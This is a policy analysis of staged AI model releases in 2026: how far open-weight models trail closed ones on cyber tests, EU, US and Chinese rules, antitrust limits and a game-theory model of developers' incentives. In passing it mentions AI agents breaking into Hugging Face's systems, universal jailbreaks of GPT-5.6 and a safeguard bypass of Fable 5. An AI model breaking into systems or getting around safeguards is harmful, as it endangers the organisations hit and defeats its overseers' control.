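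Mistral had a reasonable excuse for moving quickly. Chinese open-weight models were ahead of Large 4 on a general index, according to Mistral's model card, and the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for two months. Mistral's chief executive, Artur Mensch, weakened that excuse by claiming that Large 4 was better than the Chinese models in some areas, including cyber. He didn't name the models or the tests. If he was right, Mistral was giving attackers capabilities they didn't already have, and the case for waiting was stronger than it would seem judging by the index alone.

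### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how much earlier a closed model reached the level of the best open one. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot published it in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January; its earlier estimate was three.

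The average gap in score was 8 points, which suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. The two figures needn't match, because progress comes in jumps and the scores are uncertain (the interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3). But a closed model that has just leapt ahead may keep its lead longer than the average lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar distinction using another index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was still 9 points behind the best closed model.

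General scores are also a rough guide to hacking ability. AISI therefore tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways:

- It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program without its source code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before.
- It ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to conquer. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't a leading model for hacking.

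AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. V4-Pro fell outside that range on the network test, where it was more than seven months behind. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

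In October Epoch AI published a cyber version of its index, and GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

| Measure | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
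| Simulated network, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Simulated network, AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The true lag could be longer than public tests suggest. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It concedes that the data are imperfect, and that the hosting companies private testers use may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. CAISI, the US testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. (It evidently still publishes some evaluations of Chinese models, despite the reported instruction in June to stop.)

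The gap seems to depend on the skill, judging by Z.ai's own figures. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found and confirmed flaws slightly more often than Claude Mythos 5 (84.5% to 83.8% on one test) but was far behind at turning flaws into attacks (54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench). Nobody had independently verified these results at launch. If they are accurate, defenders can already use open models for much of the search for flaws, while attackers get less help from them with the later stages of an attack.

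### What a preview adds to the lead

Only about 20 customers could use GPT-5.6 during its 13-day preview. If an open model takes four months (122 days) to catch up, those 13 days are about 11% of the lead. If it takes seven months (213 days), they are about 6%. The 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5 are about 52% of a four-month lead and 30% of a seven-month lead.

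These percentages understate how long a head start lasts. When the preview ended, OpenAI gave the public a version with safeguards and kept the less restricted one for vetted users. Defenders therefore keep some advantage until attackers break the safeguards or an open model becomes available, and the length of the preview matters less than how well the safeguards hold up afterwards. AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 suggest that the advantage can shrink well before an open model arrives.

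A preview could also lengthen the lead. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, trained on their outputs. Z.ai didn't respond, and the claim is unproven. If open developers do catch up through distillation, they can't start until they have access to the new model, so each week of preview may delay them by up to a week. A preview wouldn't delay developers that catch up through their own research.

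### How long repairs take

Mozilla is close to the best case for defenders. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. But users still have to install the fixes. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix because some people are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A month of repairs and several months of updating might just fit into a seven-month lead, but would be tight in four months.

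Volunteer projects take much longer to patch flaws. Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November, nearly seven months after it announced Mythos Preview, showed known patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. The share would be higher for flaws reported in the spring, since maintainers had had little time to fix the latest ones. Even so, on these numbers, thousands of reported flaws would still have no known patch when an open model seven months behind was released.

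My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When GLM-5.3 launched, 53 of the flaws were public and the rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. Mozilla wrote most of its April fixes before attackers could download a model this good. A software company that starts the same clean-up now has to get each fix to users quickly, or attackers may use the published fixes to find flaws they can exploit.

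### Whether a short lead is worth having

The case against staged rollout is that it only delays most attacks if attackers can get an equally good open model within four to seven months, while most software is still unrepaired. It also keeps the tool from every defender who wasn't chosen for access. Z.ai made a version of this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and the makers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai had a model to promote, but Hugging Face's experience supports its point. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, guardrails prevented the company from using closed US models for the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

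Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The objection seems right for hospitals but is less convincing for a browser that updates itself on millions of machines.

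Supporters of staging can reply that repairs are permanent. An attacker who gets GLM-5.3 in August can't use a flaw that Mozilla repaired in April against anyone who has updated. A head start is also worthwhile even if defenders don't repair everything, since a few large companies write much of the software that most people use, and those companies patch fastest. The post on jyn.dev expresses alarm about open models but still credits Project Glasswing and Daybreak with doing a lot of good before the capability became open. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* even says that defenders can now win "decisively".

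The reply looks stronger on the present evidence, at least for a model that is well ahead. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the closed models that GLM-5.3 matched date from January or February, before Mythos Preview. By mid-October, more than six months after Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, no open model on Epoch AI's cyber index had caught up with it. But this supports restricting the unguarded version for months, and gives much weaker support to a 13-day preview of a model like GPT-5.6, which came out when Mythos-class models already existed and whose partners weren't chosen for their role in defence.

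Open-weight developers can also change the length of the lead. Z.ai's two-week delay held back an unguarded model for about as long as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview lasted, although the release of Flash weakened the effect. The White House's framework reportedly leaves out open models, so the US government probably did not require Z.ai's and Mistral's choices. Those choices are some evidence that staged rollout can spread beyond closed developers, though only in a form where anyone can eventually download the model.

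Better data could settle much of the disagreement. Investigators could record when an open model first completes The Last Ones as often as Mythos Preview did, and measure what share of the flaws found through Glasswing users' machines were protected against by then. A share of 80% would justify the head start, while 15% would mean that it mostly helped a few large companies. Investigators could also compare attacks on software that Glasswing partners had checked with attacks on similar software that they hadn't. If attackers with open models break into both equally often, the early access did little. That comparison would require the partners' names and the dates of their fixes, but Anthropic has kept many of the names private.

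## Laws, codes and agreements that could require staging

Developers apparently staged their 2026 releases by choice, except for OpenAI with GPT-5.6. The main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China don't yet require a limited preview. They mostly require a document, a test or a registration, and a developer that has met the requirement can offer the model to everyone on the same day.

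### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce those risks but leaves the details open. Independent experts supplied those details in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives eight examples of suitable safety measures, one of which is "staging the access to the model". Its examples of staging are "limiting API access to vetted users", "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring" and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". These fit Project Glasswing, the rollout of Gemini 4 Argon and Z.ai's two-week delay fairly well, although all three happened after the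 code was written.

The Code encourages staging but doesn't require it, because staging is only an example. But signatories must use safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks, and can release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under their own written criteria. If the risks aren't acceptable, signatories must reduce them before release, and the Code's options include restricting or withholding the model. A developer could therefore launch to everyone if its safeguards were strong enough, but might otherwise have to limit access.

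The criteria must include a safety margin for the chance that people get around the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks after the launch of GPT-5.6, so a regulator could fairly have asked OpenAI how its margin allowed for them.

The Code also has signatories run quick evaluations at "trigger points" in a model's life, and it suggests user access as one way to define them. A developer could use this to commit to testing again each time it admits a larger group, so that each expansion would depend on test results as well as the schedule.

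Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before placing the model on the EU market. Under the AI Act, any commercial supply counts as placing it on the market, whether paid or free, so the duty probably applies to a preview with European customers but probably not to one confined to American companies. This could give developers a reason to leave Europeans out of the first group, though European defenders would want to be included.

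Legal penalties come from the AI Act, not the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork than other companies. But under the Code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, getting access to models or recalling them. The Act also lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

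Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the part that mentions staging. Meta declined, and the Commission doesn't list DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot as signatories. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the Act's requirements, but have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

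Nearly all the leading American developers have accepted a chapter of the Code that treats staged access as a normal safety measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might indicate which practices will shape global expectations. That is plausible, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave other reasons for their 2026 previews, so the Code's influence on those previews is hard to see.

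The Code could also cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the experts cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. Most of those would be well behind the frontier, where staging usually achieves little.

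### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of that year. The laws' main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined in New York as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois also requires independent audits, which the lawyer Jonathan Tam says will begin in 2028.

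SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving it to red-teamers wouldn't trigger the report. A preview like Mythos Preview probably would on its first day, because the Glasswing partners used the model for their own security work.

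None of this requires staging, but SB 53 could let California enforce a developer's voluntary promise to stage its releases. A large developer has to comply with its own published framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI wrote that every model it rates Critical will begin with a limited preview, it could be fined for skipping the preview. It could also delete the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. This gives developers a small legal reason not to make the promise, and Mowshowitz already complains that none of them will commit to anything.

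The fines are too small to change companies' behavior much on their own. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit would be a bigger worry for a company preparing to sell shares.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. If the ban had stayed, a developer might have needed a preview to show that a risky model was safe enough to release.

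### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. On that date, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described a debate over whether Congress should override the states. Three proposals deal with stopping a dangerous model and differ mainly in who decides and how quickly.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, a requirement similar to California's. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. Assessors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell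 the Commerce Secretary.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and orders could be renewed only on a fresh finding. Restricting a model could presumably mean letting only listed organisations use it, as Secretary Lutnick did with Mythos 5 in June, so this part of the bill could produce a compulsory limited preview. The secretary would also have to state the conditions for lifting the order, and lift it once the developer met them. None of the previews in 2026 had a published condition that outsiders could check.

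Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act has similar thresholds but would let the secretary issue an order first and defend it in court afterwards.

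The controls that the June order imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the FRONTIER Act's time limits wouldn't have shortened them. But the bill's definition covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". If a hearing had confirmed Anthropic's claim that much weaker models could write the same exploit, Lutnick would have had trouble justifying the order. Under Anthropic's draft, he would have needed to persuade a judge before imposing the controls. Anthropic has an interest in making such orders harder to obtain, and waiting for a judge would allow more harm if the danger were real and spreading by the hour.

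Each bill would also limit the government's other options. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still use export controls by citing a different national-security reason. Anthropic's draft would leave less room for this by barring all other federal agencies from suspending a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to keep the ability to switch their systems off, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill has little to do with release. It would cover a system only if the computing used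 to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly launched model has no earnings from the previous year, so on that description the bill wouldn't cover it during a preview.

A "duty of care" that Senate negotiators have discussed could affect staging more. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It wasn't clear what would count as reasonable. In ordinary negligence cases, American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. If most developers staged their riskiest releases, one that didn't might have to explain why. The norm could then become close to a legal requirement, even if Congress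 never mentioned staging.

The same talks covered a federal power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge those blocks in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a stricter check in October. Independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A developer that passed the audit could still release its model to everyone at once.

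### Whether any of them will pass

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill since Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July and the House sent it to committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it on 29 November. The original would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised version would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text hadn't been released.

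The Kill Switch Act is also in committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, when all pending bills lapse. Anthropic's bill is still an early, private draft that no member has introduced.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for some kind of AI law in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. But President Trump has said existing powers are adequate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

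A law that restricts releases would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval process with proper safeguards. They also think an agency would need new legislation from Congress to run such a process. If they are right, the short time limits and court review in the FRONTIER Act seem likely to help it survive a challenge. A secret process with no deadline, like the one the White House finished in August, would be harder to defend if it became compulsory.

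### China's registration rules

China already requires checks before some AI services are released, though for a different purpose from staged rollout. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials can warn a company that doesn't comply or order it to fix the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend its service.

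China's regulator mainly checks whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content. A 2024 technical standard, for example, has developers test whether their model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. This test has little to do with whether the model can write a browser exploit. The measures also don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't clearly stop a developer from publishing weights for others to download.

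An approval requirement of this kind can still produce a staged rollout as a side effect. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, on 31 August, shortly after the measures took effect. That wait was far longer than any American preview in 2026. Baidu may have wanted some of the time to improve a weak product, but it also couldn't count on a public launch without the regulator's approval. Once a company has that approval, the measures don't require it to widen access in steps.

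### Promises by the companies

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and its published deadlines don't cover previews. An auditor might notice that a company had ignored its own release procedure, but only if the company has one and lets the auditor check whether it was followed.

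Seventeen days earlier, Dario Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Neither such agreement nor a letter like "Pacing the Frontier" obliges any of them to stage a release, because a court can't enforce general support for going slower.

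Embedded evaluators could still make staging more credible. If they could see the results of a preview, they could report whether the company widened access because the model was ready or because of a marketing deadline.

### When agreeing to wait is illegal

Antitrust law limits the industry coordination that Amodei calls for. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but competitors may independently do the same thing. If Google staged Argon because it had watched Anthropic and reached the same conclusion, there was no agreement and so no violation of Section 1. If the two companies' executives agreed that neither would release its next model before March, courts could treat this much like price-fixing and rule it illegal without weighing any benefits.

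Many useful forms of cooperation fall between these cases. Anthropic's common scale for jailbreaks, for instance, lets developers describe a problem in the same terms and leaves each to decide what to do. Courts would probably weigh the benefits of such a standard against any harm to competition. The legal risk rises if developers also agree on dates, who gets access or what to charge during a preview.

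Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. They might do better to show that joint testing gives customers a safer product.

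Government involvement gives companies only limited protection from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies claimed that officials had known about and supported their scheme to prop up petrol prices, and the court held that this gave them no immunity. Signing an accord at the White House therefore wouldn't protect a side agreement between developers about launch dates. A company is much safer if it obeys a binding order or makes its own arrangement with officials, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is similarly safe as long as each developer settles its dates with the government and not with its rivals.

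*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), proposed by a Republican congressman, would create an exemption allowing companies to coordinate to delay or limit a release to reduce serious AI risks. Companies would first have to give the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need approval, but either could ask a court to stop them. A Senate text in the Congressional Record (GovInfo) has closely matching definitions.

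The exemption would be narrow, because companies that were sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost exclusively for security. Anthropic wrote that it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of its cyber capabilities, and a plaintiff could cite that word as evidence of other motives. But the proposal counts some distillation as a security risk, particularly where it benefits China or another listed country, so wanting to prevent distillation wouldn't necessarily undermine the defence. Because the notices would stay secret, developers could lawfully coordinate a preview without customers or competitors outside the agreement knowing that anyone expected them to.

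Without an antitrust exemption, the safest way to establish a norm is through shared expectations, as Bicchieri describes, because this requires no agreement. Customers and journalists can punish a company that skips a preview. Competitors would have to be more careful, because agreeing to cut that company off could be an illegal boycott.

The table sets out where each instrument stood at the start of December 2026.

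| Instrument | Who it covers | Effect on staging | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU | Encourages it as one possible safeguard | Recall, or a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State laws in California, New York (from 2027) and Illinois (from 2027) | Mainly large frontier developers | Permits it; California can enforce a developer's own written promise | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |
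| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Permits it; the Commerce Secretary could impose it for a limited time | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for violating an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Operators of costly systems that already earn $500 million a year | Permits it | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
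| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | The largest developers | Permits it; a judge could halt a model | Contempt of court for defying the judge |
| China's Interim Measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Permits it; registration before a public launch can lead to a preview | Warning, order to correct, or suspension of the service |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Permits it | No legal penalty |
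| Amodei's proposals | Anthropic and OpenAI, for embedded evaluators only | Permits it | No legal penalty |

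## What a developer gains and loses by staging

No law yet requires developers to hold limited previews, so each one has to decide whether a preview is worthwhile, which depends partly on its rivals. A developer that makes customers wait loses little if rivals' comparable models are also restricted, but much more if one is already on sale.

### What staging costs

Developers don't publish the sales they lose during a preview. The nearest thing to an estimate is a pair of statements from Anthropic, both quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article. In an October post, Dario Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors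 and cost it revenue. Amodei had reason to overstate the loss, and companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so neither statement shows how large the loss was.

Amodei also thinks leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 would use up about 14% of a three-month lead, and the 63-day wait for Fable 5 would use up about 69%. But a preview delays only sales, and the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime.

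A developer loses more by delaying training than by staging a release. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, although UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued.

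Customers can switch only if a rival sells something comparable. OpenAI probably didn't lose much business in the eight days when Fable 5 was back on sale and GPT-5.6 was still restricted, because its customers still had GPT-5.5 and large companies rarely change suppliers within a week. An open-ended restriction is riskier. By the end of November, Anthropic had put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it got better at spotting misuse, while Google had released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain the rise.

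Waiting also annoys customers, and Altman apologised for a wait of only days for Astra. Foreign customers may matter most. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that US restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. A European bank that has seen the US government decide who gets an American model has some reason to prefer a model it can download.

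Staging may still cost less than other precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI pays for monitoring as long as it continues, while a preview costs a developer sales only until general availability.

### What staging brings in

The main benefit should be fewer incidents. For example, a preview of Fable 5's public version might have exposed the bypass that later took the model off the market, and Anthropic could have fixed it with far less disruption.

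But a developer can get much of this benefit without a preview, as the expert testing of GPT-5.6 suggested. Compared with delaying the launch for everyone, a preview brings in some revenue and gives some defenders the tool earlier.

Staging can also make a dispute with the government less costly, as when officials let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5.

There is little evidence on partners' feedback. OpenAI refined GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards after the Dragos tests, but none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has publicly described fixing a flaw that ordinary preview customers found.

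Staging clearly brings a developer publicity, but the value of that publicity is hard to estimate. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in what UA.News calls the largest stock-market listing in history. Its reputation for having built a model too dangerous to sell may have helped, but investors had many other reasons to buy.

A preview may also delay rivals that copy models through distillation, though nobody has measured by how much.

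Finally, a preview can ration computing capacity. On 11 September, eight days after Astra's rollout began, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for the model. Admitting chosen organisations first may therefore have eased a shortage as well as reducing risk. A developer that is short of capacity also loses less by staging, which may have been the case with Mythos Preview.

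### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have equally good models. Each must choose, without knowing what the other will do, between staging its release and giving the model to everyone at once. The amounts are invented and are in millions of dollars.

If both developers stage, each loses 50 in sales. If only one stages, it loses 150 and its rival gains 60. If neither stages, sales don't change. Each developer also expects to lose 75 from incidents if it stages and 200 if it doesn't. The table shows one developer's total in each case.

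| | Rival stages | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stages | −50 − 75 = **−125** | −150 − 75 = **−225** |
| Developer releases at once | +60 − 200 = **−140** | 0 − 200 = **−200** |

If the developer expects its rival to stage, it does better to stage too, losing 125 instead of 140. If it expects its rival to release at once, it does better to release at once too, losing 200 instead of 225. Each therefore stages only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they doubt the others will join in.

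Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, provide a way to calculate how much trust this takes. All three worked at OpenAI, which was then partway through the staged release of GPT-2. If p is the probability that the rival stages, staging is the better choice when

−125p − 225(1 − p) > −140p − 200(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 0.625. A developer must therefore be more than 62.5% sure of its rival.

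Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that exploits the others' restraint doesn't gain much.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Small changes in these figures can greatly change how sure the developer needs to be. If staging alone cost 130 in sales instead of 150, for example, 25% would be enough.

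A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 billion in 13 days, so a loss of $150 million would be about a tenth of its revenue for that period. That estimate seems high for a short preview, since existing customers keep paying for older models. This continuing revenue may be why OpenAI and Google held short previews in the autumn even though the public could already buy strong models from competitors.

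### When others bear the damage

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Suppose developers bear only half the losses from incidents, so that each expects to lose 37.5 if it stages and 100 if it doesn't. Everything else stays the same.

| | Rival stages | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stages | −87.5 | −187.5 |
| Developer releases at once | −40 | −100 |

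Releasing at once is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers do it and each loses 100. If both had staged, each would have lost only 87.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will stage still does 47.5 better by releasing at once.

The cooperative outcome in the original game holds only if developers bear at least 88% of the incident loss. If they bear less than 40%, both would prefer that neither stage, so they wouldn't want even an enforceable agreement to stage. They would have to bear more than 120% for staging to be the better choice whatever their rival did, which would require something like punitive damages.

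Askell and colleagues expected AI companies to bear too little of the damage their models cause. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. They thought the most plausible reason drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety in the same way is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made established industries pay for more of their failures.

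### When releasing at once carries a penalty

If the original game included an expected penalty of 50 for releasing without staging, such as a 10% chance of a shutdown that costs 500, releasing alone would cost 190 and releasing together would cost 250. Staging would then be the better choice whatever the rival does. Any expected penalty above 25 would be enough.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a government can impose this kind of loss. But the threat of suspension gives developers a reason to stage a release only if officials are less likely to suspend a staged model.

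An industry can also try to police itself. Askell and colleagues compare the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with Responsible Care, a programme run by chemical companies. People generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. According to UA.News, he thinks only a law can ensure that most of them do so. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in such a law, because penalties would least affect a company that already does what the law would require.

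### More developers and the pressure to race

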